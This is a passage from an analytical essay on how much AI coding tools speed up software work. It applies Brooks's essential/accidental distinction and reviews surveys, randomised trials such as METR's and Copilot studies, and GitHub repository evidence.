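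Better agents could reduce v without doing any conceptual work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) simulates tasks made up of many small decisions, using assumed values for the effort each step takes. In two of the simulations, a person has to specify 30% of the decisions because the agent cannot infer what the person wants. With a fairly unreliable agent, human effort averages 0.84 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. With an agent that makes fewer mistakes and catches most of them itself, human effort falls by more than half, to 0.36. Specification accounts for 0.3 units in both cases, so almost all of the saving comes from correcting fewer errors. A better agent cannot reduce human effort below 0.3 while people still specify the same decisions.

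That floor drops if AI also helps with the conceptual work. If it makes this part c times as fast, the gain, leaving v aside, is

1 / ((1 − a)/c + a/s).

With a = 0.5, s = 10 and c = 2, the payroll project takes five days of conceptual work and one day of coding, which makes it 3.3 times as fast as without AI. If conceptual work stayed at its original speed, the gain would be only 1.8, or 2 if coding took no time at all. A tenfold gain overall would need c = 10 as well. c can also fall below 1. Naur's account of programming implies that developers will sometimes have to reconstruct a design they never understood, and conceptual work may then take longer than before. At c = 0.5, the project would take 21 days, one more than without AI.

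There is some evidence that people use AI for conceptual work, but less on how much time it saves. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, surveyed employees of JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 89% of their evaluations of the coding agents they worked with, technical staff reported some use that week besides writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. This makes it doubtful that c is exactly 1, though people can use a tool for planning without planning any faster.

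Pavlenko and colleagues go further and automate part of the decision about what to build. Their targeting agent examines a database system, ranks the parts worth optimising and writes tests to measure any improvement, and an engineer can adjust the goals. They report that their wider system makes engineering three times as efficient as coding agents alone. However, they restrict it to tasks whose goal a computer can measure, such as how long a query takes. A payroll office has no comparable measurement that an agent could use to decide how to treat holiday hours.

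### Estimates of the accidental share

The limit depends on a, the accidental share of the work, and the evidence for its value is indirect. In 1986 Brooks said only that he believed conceptual work took most of the time. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, his 1995 reply to critics, he put the accidental share at "about half or less", which caps the speedup from faster coding at a factor of 2. He called this his opinion "and that is all". He found it significant that nobody had claimed a share as large as nine-tenths, but neither he nor the people who wrote to him had measured it.

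Brooks had earlier given a more detailed breakdown in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he recommended spending a third of a project's schedule on planning, a sixth on coding, a quarter on testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter on testing the complete system. If coding were the only accidental work, eliminating the time it takes would speed up the project by a factor of just 1.2. If all the testing were accidental too, the accidental share, *a*, would be two-thirds and the limit would be 3. The true limit depends on what causes the errors. A mistake in handling memory is accidental, while a failure to think of paid holidays is conceptual. Brooks blamed bugs largely on faulty ideas, which would put the limit nearer 1.2. He based the rule on his own experience of scheduling projects, long before automated testing became routine.

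Recent surveys put the time spent on coding even lower. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous week. Coding new features took about 11% of their time, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing code 5%. Only 8% of invited developers gave complete answers, and the survey took place during a company security drive that may have distorted the results.

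*Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects similar figures. The research firm IDC found in 2024 that developers spent 16% of their time on application development, and a 2025 survey of 3,500 people by the software company Atlassian found the same share. But one study that also counted activities such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) put coding at more than 60% of developers' time. If each percentage were the accidental share of the work, reducing coding time to zero would speed up the whole job by a factor of about 1.1 or 1.2 on the narrow definition of coding and 2.5 on the broad one.

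Coding time and accidental time overlap only partly, so none of these numbers measures the accidental share. Programmers make conceptual decisions while they code. Someone writing the overtime rule may notice that it does not cover workers with two hourly rates, and spend the next hour deciding what the rule should be. A timesheet would record that hour as coding. Much accidental work also happens outside coding. Developers install tools, wait for programs to build, repair faulty test machines and hold meetings about these tasks. Kumar and colleagues list setting up the development environment as a separate activity, and nearly all of it is accidental.

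A working week also includes hours that belong to neither category, such as mentoring a new colleague or sitting through a company presentation. Counting those hours lowers the limit considerably. In the Microsoft survey, coding and debugging together take 20% of the week. If they were the whole accidental share, cutting their time to zero would multiply a week's output by 1.25. But they make up roughly 65% of the time spent on coding, debugging, design and review combined, so the limit for that narrower body of work is almost 3 (a = 0.65).

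How developers divide their time also varies for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of software. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) compares how developers spent their days during the COVID-19 pandemic with earlier figures from Microsoft. Meetings took 15% of the day in the earlier figures and 8% to 10% in the pandemic sample, while coding rose slightly, from 17% to between 18% and 20%.

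A further problem is that the formula requires the accidental share *before* the speedup, and surveys of people who already use AI measure it afterward. In the 20-day project that share is 50%, but once coding is ten times as fast, it takes one day out of 11, or 9%. If developers in a survey spend 9% of their time on accidental work, that could mean AI has little left to speed up, or that it has already saved nearly half of the project's original time.

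McDaid and McDaid (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact on Software Complexity of Composable Inductive Programming using Zoea*, tried to estimate the division between essential and accidental difficulty from programs instead of working hours. In the Zoea language, a programmer gives examples of inputs and the outputs they should produce, and the compiler finds code that fits them. They compared Zoea and Python solutions to 26 small tasks. The programs averaged 124 bytes in Zoea and 126 in Python, but the typical Python program scored about twice as high on two standard measures of complexity, one that counts the separate paths through a program and one based on its operators and the values they act on. They conclude that less than half of the complexity in these tasks is essential, since the Zoea versions do the same job with half as much.

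This is a weak basis for a general estimate. The company that sells Zoea paid for the study, the tasks are tiny, and a complexity score for a finished program does not measure how long anybody worked on it. The tasks were also already specified. One Zoea program, which tests whether a text is a palindrome (reads the same backwards), consists of four examples, each a single word, a letter string or a blank. The examples do not show whether to ignore spaces and capital letters in a sentence. Somebody would have to decide that in any language, and neither complexity score includes that effort.

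The evidence is consistent with an accidental share anywhere from well under a quarter to about two-thirds, depending on what counts as the job. None of these sources supports an accidental share of nine-tenths for software work in general. Luu put the essential part of his own tasks at 1% or less in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, but he rejects the idea of a fixed share.

### What happens when people change their tasks

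The formula also assumes that people do the same work after AI arrives as before, only faster. In practice, faster coding leads them to take on different work. Economists have the same problem measuring the cost of living, because shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

METR's May 2026 note, *Task Substitution and Uplift*, distinguishes three measures of how much AI helps. Uplift on old tasks is how much AI speeds up the tasks people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the tasks they choose with AI would have taken without it. Uplift in value is how much more their output is worth after they have rearranged their time as they see fit.

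METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. Before AI, the engineer produces four of each per day. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, they produce four documents and eight pull requests a day. The original output would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new output would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is somewhere between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for documents.

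To get an exact figure, METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. An engineer who maximises this always spends half the day on each. The table shows the results when pull requests become two, five and ten times as fast. METR itself works through the first two.

| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
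|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 124% | 200% |
| 10 | 82% | 216% | 450% |

The column for old tasks uses Brooks's formula with a = 0.5. His limit therefore applies to how fast people can get through their existing work. The value of their output can rise by more, and under METR's square-root rule it can rise without limit, because enough pull requests can make up for any shortage of documents.

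That rule is probably too generous for coding and conceptual work, since no amount of code makes up for a missing decision about overtime. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when people need the two in fixed proportions and 1 under the square-root rule. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses the activity of GitHub developers to estimate that σ is 0.25 between AI-assisted output at one stage of production and human effort at the next. Even if coding took no time, value would rise by a factor of at most (1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ)). With a = 0.5, this gives Brooks's limit of 2 when σ is 0, and about 2.5 when σ is 0.25.

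Even this gain depends on people moving the time they save into the remaining work. If the developers in the example spent that time on something else and did no more conceptual work than before, coding that took no time would raise output by only about 26%. The figures are rough because Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity for stages such as turning code into pull requests and releases. Conceptual work may be harder or easier to replace than the effort at those stages.

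METR's ranking of the three measures also depends on certain conditions. In a companion paper, *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the ranking holds for a person who divides a fixed amount of time to produce the most value, where doubling every task doubles the value. The person must also know which tasks AI speeds up. The order may even be reversed for people who misjudge this, or who use AI on unsuitable tasks in order to learn.

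The speedup from AI most overstates the value it adds on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would otherwise have taken months, so the speedup was enormous. Cunningham and Whitfill take the fact that he had built practically none before as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to that effort. They suggest that such tasks may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while national statistics show modest growth.

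The payroll manager's question about shift patterns is a task of this kind. If an agent cuts the analysis from about 120 hours to four, the programmer can truthfully report working 30 times as fast, but the firm gains only a few hundred dollars, minus the cost of the afternoon's work. Some tasks that people used to leave undone are worth more. That nobody did this analysis before shows only that it was worth less than three weeks' pay. A project that would have taken ten people a year could be worth several million dollars and still have cost more than it was worth.

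Choices of this kind also distort estimates of s. Tamkin and McCrory estimated a productivity gain of about 17% by combining an 80% time saving on requests to the Claude chatbot with the share of work those requests cover. Discussing this estimate, METR points out that within any broad type of work, people bring Claude the tasks it handles best. An 80% time saving is a fivefold speedup, but it may not apply to the other tasks, so using s = 5 for all of a developer's coding would exaggerate the gain.

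In an experiment that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, the selection worked in the opposite direction. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone but that AI could do in two. Some also said they now attempted different types of tasks, chosen to suit the strengths of AI agents.

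Task substitution also makes records of working time harder to interpret. If coding becomes faster and people write the same amount of code, their coding hours fall. But METR's engineer spends four hours a day on pull requests before and after AI, and writes twice as many with it. A company that looked only at timesheets would see no change in the share of time spent coding, even though coding had become twice as fast.

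## Randomised trials and laboratory experiments

A randomised trial can estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which a timesheet cannot show. Chance decides who may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the groups should differ little except in access to AI, so a large difference in results is probably due to that access. Researchers usually report the effect with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. If the interval includes zero, the tool may have made no difference.

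What a trial measures also depends on how much participants know when they start. If researchers ask programmers to write the overtime rule and tell them that paid holidays don't count towards the 40 hours, the trial measures almost only accidental work, because somebody has already made that decision. If the programmers were given only the manager's sentence, the trial would also measure how they dealt with the gap in it.

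### Trials of autocomplete and early chatbots

Several widely cited trials tested the first coding assistants, which coding agents have since overtaken. The results show how those early tools affected well-specified work, but they are little help in estimating the size of today's gains.

In a 2023 experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 21% to 89%, or 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The task was specified about as fully as a task can be, because the programmers could read the automatic tests that their server had to pass. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker,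 Rush and colleagues, 2025) points this out and adds that the model had probably met many similar servers in its training data.

In 2024, Google ran a trial with 96 of its own engineers, testing three AI features at once. All participants worked on the same assigned task in C++, which *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes as complex and "enterprise-grade", meaning typical of a large company. Becker and colleagues cite a 21% speedup, but the interval around that estimate is very wide, according to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*.

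In *Rocks Coding, Not Development*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of work in one experiment. Their 109 participants were students at a Beijing university, mostly postgraduates, with at least a year's experience of professional development, usually as interns. Some solved two programming puzzles, while the others fixed two real bugs in a small Python program that displays the profile pictures of WeChat users. The researchers randomly assigned both the task and access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

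On the puzzles, participants with ChatGPT took 37 minutes on average, compared with 45 without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 3% of the time. On the bugs, the averages were 34 and 36 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT did not significantly improve the quality of the solutions to either task.

Wang and colleagues think their findings support Brooks to some degree, because a realistic development task, unlike a puzzle, requires a conceptual model of the system. Their experiment is weak evidence for that. The bug reports described what was wrong, and each repair needed only a few changed lines in one file. Participants had to understand existing code, but not decide what the program should do. With about 27 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit in bug fixing.

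Results also depended on how people used ChatGPT. Of the 25 who could use it to fix the bugs, eight pasted in the instructions and code and left the rest to the model. They often gave up or finished with a poor solution. Another 12 asked it to explain parts of the code and then discussed possible repairs with it.

The largest of these early trials took place in ordinary working conditions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies gave a random subset of them an assistant that suggests code completions. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more. Lobentanzer reports smaller effects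 of 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests per week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture. Demirer told MIT Sloan that only about 60% of developers had adopted the tool after a year.

These developers were doing their normal jobs, so they received no special specification. But a count of completed tasks can rise for reasons other than productivity. Becker and colleagues note that AI might lead people to split the same work into smaller pull requests. The count also doesn't show who settled the requirements for each task, or how long that took.

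### METR's trial with experienced maintainers

In the first half of 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR tested AI with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The developers had an average of five years of experience with their project, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers chose tasks from their own work and defined them before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one, so splitting up the work afterwards could not inflate the result.

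Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers could use it on 136 of the 246 tasks. They could choose any AI tool, and mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

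Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate corrects for the fact that the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions. Without the correction, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI.

The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated a 20% reduction. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economics specialists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. The correlation between their predicted and actual times was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

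Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it slowed them down. They also knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI did worse on such projects. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Finally, the AI did not use important knowledge about the code that nobody had written down.

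Unwritten knowledge matters most for Brooks's distinction. Suppose a maintainer of the payroll program knows that the bank's software rejects any payment file containing a negative amount. The firm therefore deducts overpaid overtime from the next month's wages. An assistant without this information may write a sensible-looking correction that the bank rejects. Brooks would call this a problem of conformity, and Naur would count the knowledge as part of the programmers' theory of the program. But somebody settled the question long ago, and the assistant lacks a fact that a colleague could state in one sentence.

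*Agentic Much?* (2026) summarises an observational study of 19 developers using Cursor that gives some support to this reading. The main barrier to using the agent well was missing project-specific or tacit knowledge, and developers who supplied it had more success. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that some of these developers gave the agent the entire task, while others divided it into parts with the agent's help and had it solve each part. The second group did better, though more skilled developers may have been more likely to work that way.

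Lobentanzer attributes METR's slowdown to checking and repairing the AI's code, but the screen recordings suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour task. Becker and colleagues found that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or about 19 minutes of the longer task. Developers also saved some time on writing code and looking things up, so other losses must have made up the difference. They spent some time writing requests to the AI, and the recordings also show more time with no activity on the screen.

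The evidence weighed against several simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Developers also did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. It is less clear whether they did more work on the AI tasks. They wrote 47% more lines of code per predicted hour on those tasks, but those who said a task had grown were slowed down less. Becker and colleagues warn that the study is too small for firm conclusions about any single factor.

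The task descriptions ranged from brief problem statements to detailed analyses, so developers had to work out some requirements during the timed work. However, METR asked for tasks of at most two hours and had developers divide longer ones before timing began, so the trial did not time this part of the design work. It also excluded meetings and other non-programming work.

### The follow-up and the tasks it missed

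METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explain why they no longer trust its design. Some of the new repositories were smaller and younger, with more greenfield work (writing new programs instead of changing existing ones). Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex came into wider use during the year.

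This time, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup can't be attributed to better tools alone, because the group also changed when six of the original 16 developers did not return.

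METR thinks the measured gains were too low because developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours unaided. AI cuts the time by 5% on five of them and by 50% on the other five, which is a saving of 27.5% overall. If the developer submits only the five tasks with the small saving, the measured saving will be 5%.

People who expected the most from AI also tended to stay out of the trial. METR now paid $50 an hour, and an increasing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI at that rate. Others joined but left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The working times had also become unreliable, because some developers did something else while an agent was running and could not easily say which task that time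 belonged to.

The argument about missing tasks assumes that developers know where AI will help them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants were wrong even about the direction of the effect. TFD (2026) checked the assumption against the published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Before each coin toss, developers had predicted how long the task would take with and without AI. AI reduced the actual time by an estimated 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, 5% on the remaining tasks, and 6% overall.

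So the predictions seem to contain some information, though much less than the developers believed. TFD gives no intervals for these estimates and uses a one-hour threshold chosen partly because it made the contrast larger. TFD gets a speedup of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data. This isn't an upper limit, because the missing tasks may differ from any that developers submitted.

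People's impressions of their own speed have been wrong in both directions. In METR's first trial, developers thought they were faster when they were slower. The freelancers in Peng's study guessed that Copilot had made them about 35% more productive, below the measured 56%, according to Lobentanzer. A company therefore can't correct its developers' reports by subtracting a fixed amount. METR has doubts about its own 2026 survey for this reason, after its staff, who know these results, gave lower estimates than any other group.

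### Experiments with agents

By 2026, researchers struggled to find developers willing to work without AI, and several compared one AI tool with another. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes one such experiment by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI. Twenty experienced Copilot users, all new to agents, attempted realistic set tasks with Copilot and with OpenHands, a coding agent, in random order. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. They completed some tasks only with the agent, such as collecting data from websites and analysing it.

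In a laboratory study reported in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people worked with AI assistants and 14 without, all with a 25-minute limit. Those with AI completed more of every subtask, and all ten participants who solved everything correctly were in that group. But the group without AI was so small that this would have happened about 11% of the time even if AI had made no difference to who solved everything.

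The results were much worse in a specialised field. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, a company that programs industrial robots. On two "focus days" eight weeks apart, the engineers worked on six kinds of task from their normal jobs, half of them with an agent. They swapped conditions on the second day, though one engineer was absent. The written task descriptions were similar to those in real projects. AKE was not allowed to send customers' code to a cloud service, so the agent, Claude Code, ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a model the company could keep on its own server.

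The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, and 14 of 21 without it. The head of the team rated how well the solutions worked from 1 to 5. His average rating was 1.7 with the agent and 2.3 without it on the first day, and 1.8 and 2.3 on the second. He knew which solutions came from the agent, which may have influenced his ratings.

Work with the agent kept pace with unaided work on both days in only one kind of task, writing the robot's movements in both directions between every pair of positions on a list. This is repetitive, well-specified work, where one would expect AI to help most. But the agent did not help with another repetitive task, in which the engineers had to copy existing routines, rename variables and call the new routines at the right points in the program. Engineers working without AI took between 18 and 42 minutes, while all three who used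 the agent reached the 60-minute limit.

Some of this loss came from the way people used the agent. They asked it to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and it regenerated large parts of the program each time. The only engineer who finished a task with the agent on the second day was the one with the most experience of AI. The most frequent complaint was the agent's errors on the first day and the effort of explaining the task on the second. This change fits Sirqueira and Faciroli's view that AI moves effort towards specification, but the evidence for the change is only four remarks. The leading models of 2026 are much more capable than the one AKE used, so the study is better evidence about that company's restrictions than about what agents can do.

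METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment with stronger models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an existing AI model further. They were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

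This task had an exact goal but left the method open. Participants had to decide which parts of the script to change and how, which is design work in Brooks's sense. The gain from the newer model may therefore include help with design, but the script's speed alone can't show how much of the gain came from good ideas and how much from quick coding. The task didn't require participants to find out whether users needed a faster script.

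In the trial with the most open goals, the participants were social scientists rather than software developers, and they pursued their own research questions. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that researchers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of access to Claude Code and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but did not submit or post more papers.

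This is what one would expect if AI sped up data analysis but not the rest of the research. There are two other possible explanations. Six months is a short time to begin and finish a social science study. The offer also changed people's habits only moderately, because the control group could use AI too. For example, 34% of those with free access used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group.

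### Whether people understand and can maintain the code

Developers who finish sooner may write code that is harder to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI. In the second, other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

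In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower with AI. Among people who used AI habitually, the average speedup was 55.9%. Only the second phase was a randomised trial, so differences between the participants may explain some of this effect. The work took place in late 2024, when most participants used autocomplete or chat, and nobody gave an autonomous agent the whole task.

In the second phase, developers extended the AI-assisted code slightly faster than the rest, but chance could explain the difference. Borg and colleagues also measured the code with CodeHealth, a score developed by CodeScene, where Borg works. The score falls when a file contains patterns known to make code hard to read. Code from habitual AI users scored significantly higher. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that AI-assisted code is harder to change for developers who didn't write it, at least in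 a small application.

The second phase did not test Naur's worry, which was about how well developers understand programs they built themselves, because everyone in that phase received code that someone else had built. A test would require the original developers to return months later and change their own programs. Those who had relied on AI might then need longer than those who had not, even if both programs were equally readable.

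Anthropic's 2026 study of skill formation examined how well developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with and without AI. Lobentanzer reports that AI use impaired their conceptual understanding and their ability to read code and find errors, and did not save a significant amount of time on average. The participants were learning something new, so the findings may not apply to experienced developers working on a program they already know. If they do apply, developers who save time on code by using AI may have to spend more time on conceptual work when they next change it.

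### What a fixed task can show about specification

Most of these researchers fixed the task before they started timing, so that they could compare the groups' times. But fixing the task removes most of the specification work from the experiment. Such a trial can show that AI speeds up accidental work, but it includes too little essential work to show that this part takes as long as before.

The freelancers in Peng's trial knew exactly what their server had to do, but each still had to design it by choosing its parts and how they would fit together. Copilot may have made some of those choices by suggesting a usual structure. The 55.8% reduction in completion time could therefore include time saved on essential work, which by Brooks's definition includes design. If so, the best-known evidence that AI speeds up coding may also be weak evidence that it helps with simple design.

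Disappointing results are just as hard to attribute to one kind of difficulty. The maintainers in METR's trial may have lost time because the AI didn't know their projects, because it made coding errors, or both. To separate these causes, a trial would have to vary only the specification.

Logan Bennett and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University designed a trial registered as *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to work without AI, with a weaker model or with a choice of weaker and stronger models, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Each participant has two blocks of seven tasks, with three and a half hours per block. All the tasks add features to an internal program that the firm has never published, so neither the participants nor the models have seen it before. The researchers score the solutions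 with tests that participants cannot see while they write the code.

In one block, a formal assignment states every rule. In the other, the participant receives the transcript of an interview in which someone without technical training explains informally what is needed. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less with the transcripts, and that the difference will be greater for the stronger models. The registration contains no results. If AI helped equally in both blocks, that would cast doubt on the idea that its benefits depend on somebody else writing a formal specification.

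Even this experiment covers only part of the work of specification, because both formats contain all the information needed to pass every test. In the payroll example, the manager would mention somewhere in the interview that holidays do not count, and the participant or the AI would have to notice it. Neither would have to discover that the manager had never thought about holidays. The researchers also removed every task that the strongest available model solved at the first attempt when given the formal assignment. This makes the remaining tasks a better test of what people add, but the trial will probably understate the benefit of AI on ordinary, well-specified work as a result.

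*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) describes an experiment in which interviewers talk over Zoom to a stakeholder, a person with an interest in the planned program. For some interviewers, an AI system writes a list of questions in advance and manages it during the conversation. This design could show whether AI helps people find requirements that nobody has yet stated. The most useful measure would be how many important requirements each group finds and misses. Only the interviewers with AI rate its usefulness in a survey afterwards, and METR's first trial shows that such opinions can be far from the truth.

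In the table below, participants in the upper rows received the most complete specifications. The effects do not shrink steadily from top to bottom, but the tools, participants and outcomes also change from row to row, so the table can't show whether AI helps less when the specification is less complete. Varying the specification within a single trial would test this better. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used only five. Percentages in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

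| What participants received | Study and tool | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set task with tests they could read | Peng and colleagues, Copilot | 95 freelancers | 55.8% less time (21% to 89%) |
| Puzzles with automatic scoring | Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT | Part of a group of 109 students | 18% less time |
| Exact goal, open method | METR, Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | Participants in a pilot | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |
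| Every rule, in a formal assignment or an interview transcript | Logan Bennett and colleagues, Copilot with Claude models | 6,806 employees of an IT firm | No results in the registration |
| Set task typical of a large company | Google's trial, three AI features | 96 engineers | 21% faster, with a very wide interval |
| Set subtasks | *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, various assistants | 62 with AI, 14 without | Higher completion rate with AI |
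| Realistic set tasks | Carnegie Mellon and All Hands AI, OpenHands against Copilot | 20 Copilot users | 60% correct with the agent, 25% with Copilot |
| A feature to add to an existing program | Borg and colleagues, mostly autocomplete and chat | 151 in two phases | 30.7% lower median time, no significant effect on later changes by others |
| Written descriptions as in normal projects | Fares and Herbold, Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B | 4 robotics engineers | 4 of 21 tasks finished with the agent, 14 of 21 without |
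| Reports of real bugs | Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT | Part of a group of 109 students | 4% less time, not significant |
| Their own tasks, from brief notes to detailed analyses | Becker and colleagues, mostly Cursor with Claude | 16 maintainers | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| Their own tasks, described in advance | METR's follow-up, AI tools of late 2025 | 10 returning and 47 new developers | Returning: 18% less time (38% less to 9% more). New: 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
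| Their ordinary work | Cui and colleagues, code completion | 4,867 developers | 26% more completed tasks (about 6% to 46%) |
| Nothing beyond their own research questions | Anthropic, Claude Code | 400 social scientists and a control group | 14% more projects started, no more papers |

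## What repositories show about the work developers do with AI

Most trials assign the task, so they cannot show which tasks people choose to take on with AI. Code repositories, where projects store their programs, keep a record of this. Each saved change, called a commit, includes the edited lines, the author, the date and a short message about its purpose. GitHub has millions of public commits, so researchers can compare the amount and kind of work before and after a coding assistant arrived.

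Repositories don't record most conceptual work. If the payroll firm decides that paid holidays do not count towards the 40 hours, the commit may change a single line, whether the manager took one minute or three weeks to decide.

### Comparing groups that chance did not create

Many of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose one group of developers gets a coding assistant and goes from 20 commits a quarter to 30, while a similar group without it goes from 20 to 24. The second group's increase is an estimate of how much the first group would have increased without the assistant, so the estimated effect is (30 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 6 commits a quarter.

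The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. Researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still affect one group just as the assistant arrives. For example, developers often try a new tool when they start a new project, and they would have been busier that month anyway. The comparison group may also use AI in ways that leave no trace on GitHub, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

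### Copilot and open-source packages in 2021 and 2022

When GitHub made Copilot available in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, although the model behind it could write both. This business decision made an unusually good comparison possible. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) compares 1,187 Python packages (bundles of reusable code that volunteers maintain), each paired with an R package that had been similarly active. The study stops at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which gave R programmers an assistant as well, so its results concern autocomplete, an earlier form of these tools.

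After Copilot arrived, quarterly commits to the Python packages rose by 4.9 to 6.8 more than commits to the R packages, depending on the statistical method. That difference is 28% to 40% of the Python packages' earlier average of 17.2. The effect on people who used Copilot was probably larger, because not every contributor to the Python packages used it.

Other events can also change the number of commits. Yeverechyahu and colleagues separately compared the Python packages' activity from 2020 to 2022 with their activity from 2016 to 2018, and found an increase of 20% to 27%. They began the earlier period in spring 2016 because a new version of Python and Google's release of its TensorFlow library had made the preceding months exceptionally busy. A similar event around October 2021 would have inflated the main estimate. But it probably would not have affected other languages in the same way,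 and comparing Rust, which Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it did not, gave similar results.

They mainly wanted to know which kind of work grew. They call a contribution substantive if it adds something new, which requires the contributor to first work out which problem is worth solving. An incremental contribution improves what already exists. Substantive contributions are close to Brooks's essence, but a computer cannot identify them directly from a commit, so they sorted the commits in two ways.

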